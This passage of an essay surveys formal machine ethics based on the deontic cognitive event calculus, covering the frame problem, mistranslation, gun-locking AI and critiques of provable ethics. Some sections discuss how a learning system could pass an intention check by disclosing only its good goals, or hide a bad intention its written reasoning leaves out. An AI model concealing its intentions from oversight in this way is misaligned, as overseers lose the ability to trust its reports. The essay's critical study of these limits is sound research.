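The test works only if the agent's reasons are stated correctly. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss on time. If his plan mentions only meetings with his boss, it passes, because such meetings are rare and the city wouldn't react. Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when picking up his children, his real plan is to use it whenever he is late for something important, and that plan fails. Human programmers have to work out these plans and supply the facts.

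Their approach would not replace the lab's inputs either. The test for theft yields prohibitions, so a duty to save P1 and P2 would have to come from another of their principles, under which agents must maximize utility among the plans that pass the other tests. That principle again requires a utility function. Their principle of autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's plans, for instance by killing them without their consent, would seem to rule out throwing the switch, but double effect permits it. A designer who derives duties from the consistency of reasons still has to choose between theories that give different verdicts on the trolley case.

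### Turning the world into formulas

Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect ethical reasoner would misbehave if its inputs were wrong. He directs this objection at machine ethics generally, and cites the 2006 proposal by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello as one of the systems that assume they will be given a well-formed moral problem.

He imagines a robot with a single rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. If the operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, the robot refuses. But if the operator positions it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, it crashes into the tower, because it has no rule about what happens when it drives into cans. Its programmers can add that rule, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another tower or fall when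 its neighbour does. If they add every rule that might matter, the robot may spend all its time checking whether its orders would indirectly knock down the tower.

The event calculus's answer to the frame problem makes this worse, because it assumes that any effect missing from the description does not occur. If nobody has written down that a falling tower can topple the one next to it, the prover concludes that the red tower stays up, and the order passes as harmless.

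The operator also lies, saying that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the tower's owner has given it to him. If the robot believes him, it does wrong. If it stops believing anyone who has given an unethical order, it becomes useless to a person who merely forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out whether the operator knows the rule, knows what the order will do, and still wants it carried out.

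This is a point in the calculus's favour, because its operators for knowledge and desire can express all three conditions. But the printed rules handle lies badly. Suppose the operator can see that the tower is red and says that it is green. The robot can conclude from R1 and R2 that he believes it is red. It also concludes that he believes it is green, because R12 makes hearers believe that speakers are sincere. Since these beliefs are contradictory, R_B leads the robot to attribute every other belief to him, including the belief that he owns the tower. The robot cannot conclude that he is lying. A better R12 would let the hearer conclude only that the speaker *wants* to be believed.

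English brings further difficulties. "The patient may not take penicillin" can be a prohibition or a prediction. "The robot doesn't have to disconnect her" and "the robot has to not disconnect her" differ only in where the negation goes, but the first permits an act that the second forbids. Experts make such mistakes too, as a misplaced negation in the lab's F1 shows. The Nao robots' language system avoided these choices only because its assumptions were written for a single question.

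Language models are an obvious candidate for this translation, and researchers have begun to use them alongside the event calculus. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) uses a simplified version with three predicates, for facts that hold, start and stop over a finite series of moments. These correspond to part of DCEC's first-order core. A translator for the full calculus would also have to choose the right operators and nest them correctly. DCEC's sorts would catch some errors, such as a duty assigned to a knife, but a formula with a misplaced "not" is still grammatical, and a proof can be valid even though it relies on that mistranslation. One safeguard would be to translate each formula back into English and have a person check it against the original.

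### Checking systems that learn

The tests for double effect need formulas about what an agent intends, and most systems that learn from data don't contain any. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord anticipated this objection in 2017 and proposed a separate layer that would check a system built in any way, including a neural network, much as a software verifier checks a program somebody else wrote.

The layer can't work on a complete black box, which only takes in percepts and puts out actions, because two systems that act alike may have different intentions. Asking such a system what it intends would make the check rely on an honest answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore state a "gray-box" requirement that it be possible, at any moment, to establish what the system intends and does not intend, and which acts are forbidden to it.

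One objection is that a system's intentions could be worked out from its utilities. Defenders of the calculus reply that winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably won't. The defenders believe that intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and regard how these produce intentions as an open question.

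They sketch how two kinds of system could meet the requirement. A STRIPS-style planner receives an explicit goal, so its intention is known, and it needs only a ranking of its actions from forbidden to obligatory. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent chooses actions to maximize a reward without seeing the full state of the world. The agent has no other goal, and the states have no parts that could be called good or bad effects. They therefore divide each state into variables, give each value of a variable a utility μ, and define the reward as the sum of these utilities. The designer can add goal states, which then count as the system's intentions.

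This works for the planner but less well for the POMDP, where the function μ serves both as the system's reward and as the measure of good and bad. If the lab's car has learned a positive reward for killing dogs, a dead dog counts as a good effect, and the doctrine allows the car to intend it. Using a separate, human-made utility for the ethical test would solve this, but the check would still depend on the goal states. If the designer's only goal state is "arrive at the destination", the check finds no intention to kill dogs, whatever the car has learned. A system can therefore pass F3b by disclosing its good intentions and omitting the rest.

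A language model that writes out its reasoning before acting provides the kind of self-report that worried Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. A plan to do harm in that text would be good evidence of a bad intention, but the model could still have a bad intention without writing out such a plan.

In the joint paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that ethical principles are *declarative*, meaning that they consist of statements, and that machine learning alone can therefore never automate ethics. The premise is plausible, but a system can obey a declarative rule without containing a statement of it. Their own layer for checking neural networks depends on this being possible. Dennis accepts that machine learning may be enough for some applications if suitable training data exist, but she doubts that anyone knows what such data would look like for ethics in general.

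The lab has also applied the gray-box requirement to people. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. In the first of two simulations, the AI locks a would-be killer's rifle. In the second, it lets someone shoot him, because the doctrine of double effect permits killing him to save four police officers. ShadowProver took less than a second for the first and 3 seconds for the second, and Bringsjord and colleagues call both simulations simple.

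"AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More" anticipates the objection that criminals will use smuggled guns, and replies that AI elsewhere in a city could watch for them. It also considers the objection that hackers could remove the AI, and replies that engineers could build it into the hardware. Neither reply addresses how the AI would know what a man in a car park intends, which is harder to establish than a planner's goal.

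Their main premise is also too broad. It forbids anyone to block another human's goal unless double effect overrides the prohibition. Taken literally, this covers the AI, which knows the killer's goal and blocks it by locking his gun. The informal version protects only innocent people. Adding that condition to the formula would fix the problem, but then the AI would have to determine who is innocent.

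### What a proof guarantees

In Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that the actions of a Four Steps robot are by definition the conclusions of formal proofs or arguments, and that a program can check every step of these against the rules. They look forward to a time when only formally verifiable AI systems are allowed to take ethically significant actions.

One illustration moves the switch case to a freight yard, with five robots on one track and one on the other. A robot that follows the doctrine of double effect recognizes the situation and throws the switch. But the doctrine only determines whether throwing the switch is *permissible*. For the robot to do it, the company must also have given it a duty or a goal to save the five.

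The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in 2014 that machine ethics may help guide some systems in some settings but cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, so other social and technical measures will be necessary. Dennis objects more specifically to the lab's approach, arguing that even a system that reasons correctly from an ethical principle needs testing, because people still have to describe the consequences of each action and can make mistakes.

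She gives the example of a smart home that should turn on the lights when people have to evacuate at night. The lights use electricity, which somebody may have listed as a harm. The designers then have to specify either that the system doesn't intend this use or that the use isn't harmful. Under the lab's F4, only the second specification would work. If the description includes the fact that lamps need electricity, removing everything that mentions electricity also removes the light. Using electricity then counts as a means to the evacuation, so F4 forbids turning on the lights.

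Dennis recommends checking the description as well as the reasoning. One method is *model checking*, in which a program explores every path through a finite scenario and tests whether each satisfies a given property. Applied to the lab's trolley cases, it might have exposed conditions, such as the printed F2, that give the wrong verdict. She also doubts that there is a philosophically satisfactory definition of a machine intending something, or foreseeing it without intending it. If she is right, a valid proof that a robot did not intend a harm may still not show what people want to know.

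Nallur objects to choosing an ethical theory in advance. A caregiver using a care home's telepresence robot may need to see a resident by video in her bedroom, where she expects privacy. A theory based on duties and one based on consequences may give different answers about whether to allow this. Nallur would have the robot follow whichever principle the people affected prefer in that kind of case. This suits decisions that mostly concern one person. But if the resident and the caregiver disagree, the robot needs a further principle to decide whose preference counts.

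Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that this problem is serious. As far as they can tell after formalizing the main ethical theories, each contradicts every other, so a robot can't simply adopt all of them. They hope to find a minimal selection that avoids the conflicts but say their solution is not ready to recommend. They also worry that more powerful unethical machines could easily overpower a Four Steps robot.

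The four researchers still agree that most current applications in which a machine's decisions have ethical effects should use formal reasoning. They also agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring systems after deployment are currently essential, which in practice concedes Dennis's point. They disagree about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu present the existence of such agents as a theorem, but its proof relies on defining a moral agent as one capable of the Four Steps, and Nallur and Dennis doubt that definition.

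### Use outside the lab

In the joint paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also write that they see no reason, apart from money and talent, why governments should not require companies that use AI in transport to provide systems like the freight-yard robots. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of small scenarios, such as the trolley, the market and the rifle, written by the people who designed the logic. The robot demonstrations are of the same kind.

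Miroslav Vacura of the University of Economics in Prague has built on the calculus independently. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020) describes an *ontology*, a structured vocabulary that lets programs exchange data, for agents such as self-driving cars that have to take account of one another's actions. Vacura based it on DCEC\* because AI researchers already knew its concepts. He kept its events, mental states and duties, and added aversion, prohibition and permission. After testing, he moved further from the calculus to make the ontology easier to understand in practice.

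Vacura stores the content of each mental state separately so that agents can hold inconsistent beliefs. He also makes DCEC\*'s inference rules optional to keep the ontology lightweight. This avoids some of the problems R_B causes, but by the lab's own account, the rules give "knows" and "intends" their meaning. Vacura has therefore adopted the calculus's vocabulary more than its logic. His work is evidence that the calculus's concepts are useful to others, but it doesn't test the provers or their ethical verdicts.

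*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) treats obligations as things that actions can produce, and expresses them in the *situation calculus*, an older theory of change. It acknowledges that the event calculus can also express obligations, but prefers the situation calculus because it has GOLOG, a programming language for building complex actions out of simple ones. This objection is more practical than logical. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that designers could replace the event calculus in DCEC with the situation calculus.

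A more demanding test would give several teams the same written dilemmas and have each formalize them without seeing the others' work. Any differences between the resulting verdicts would measure how much depends on who writes the formulas. Dennis notes that benchmarks for ethical decisions are still only small, ad hoc collections of examples, so someone would first have to write the dilemmas.
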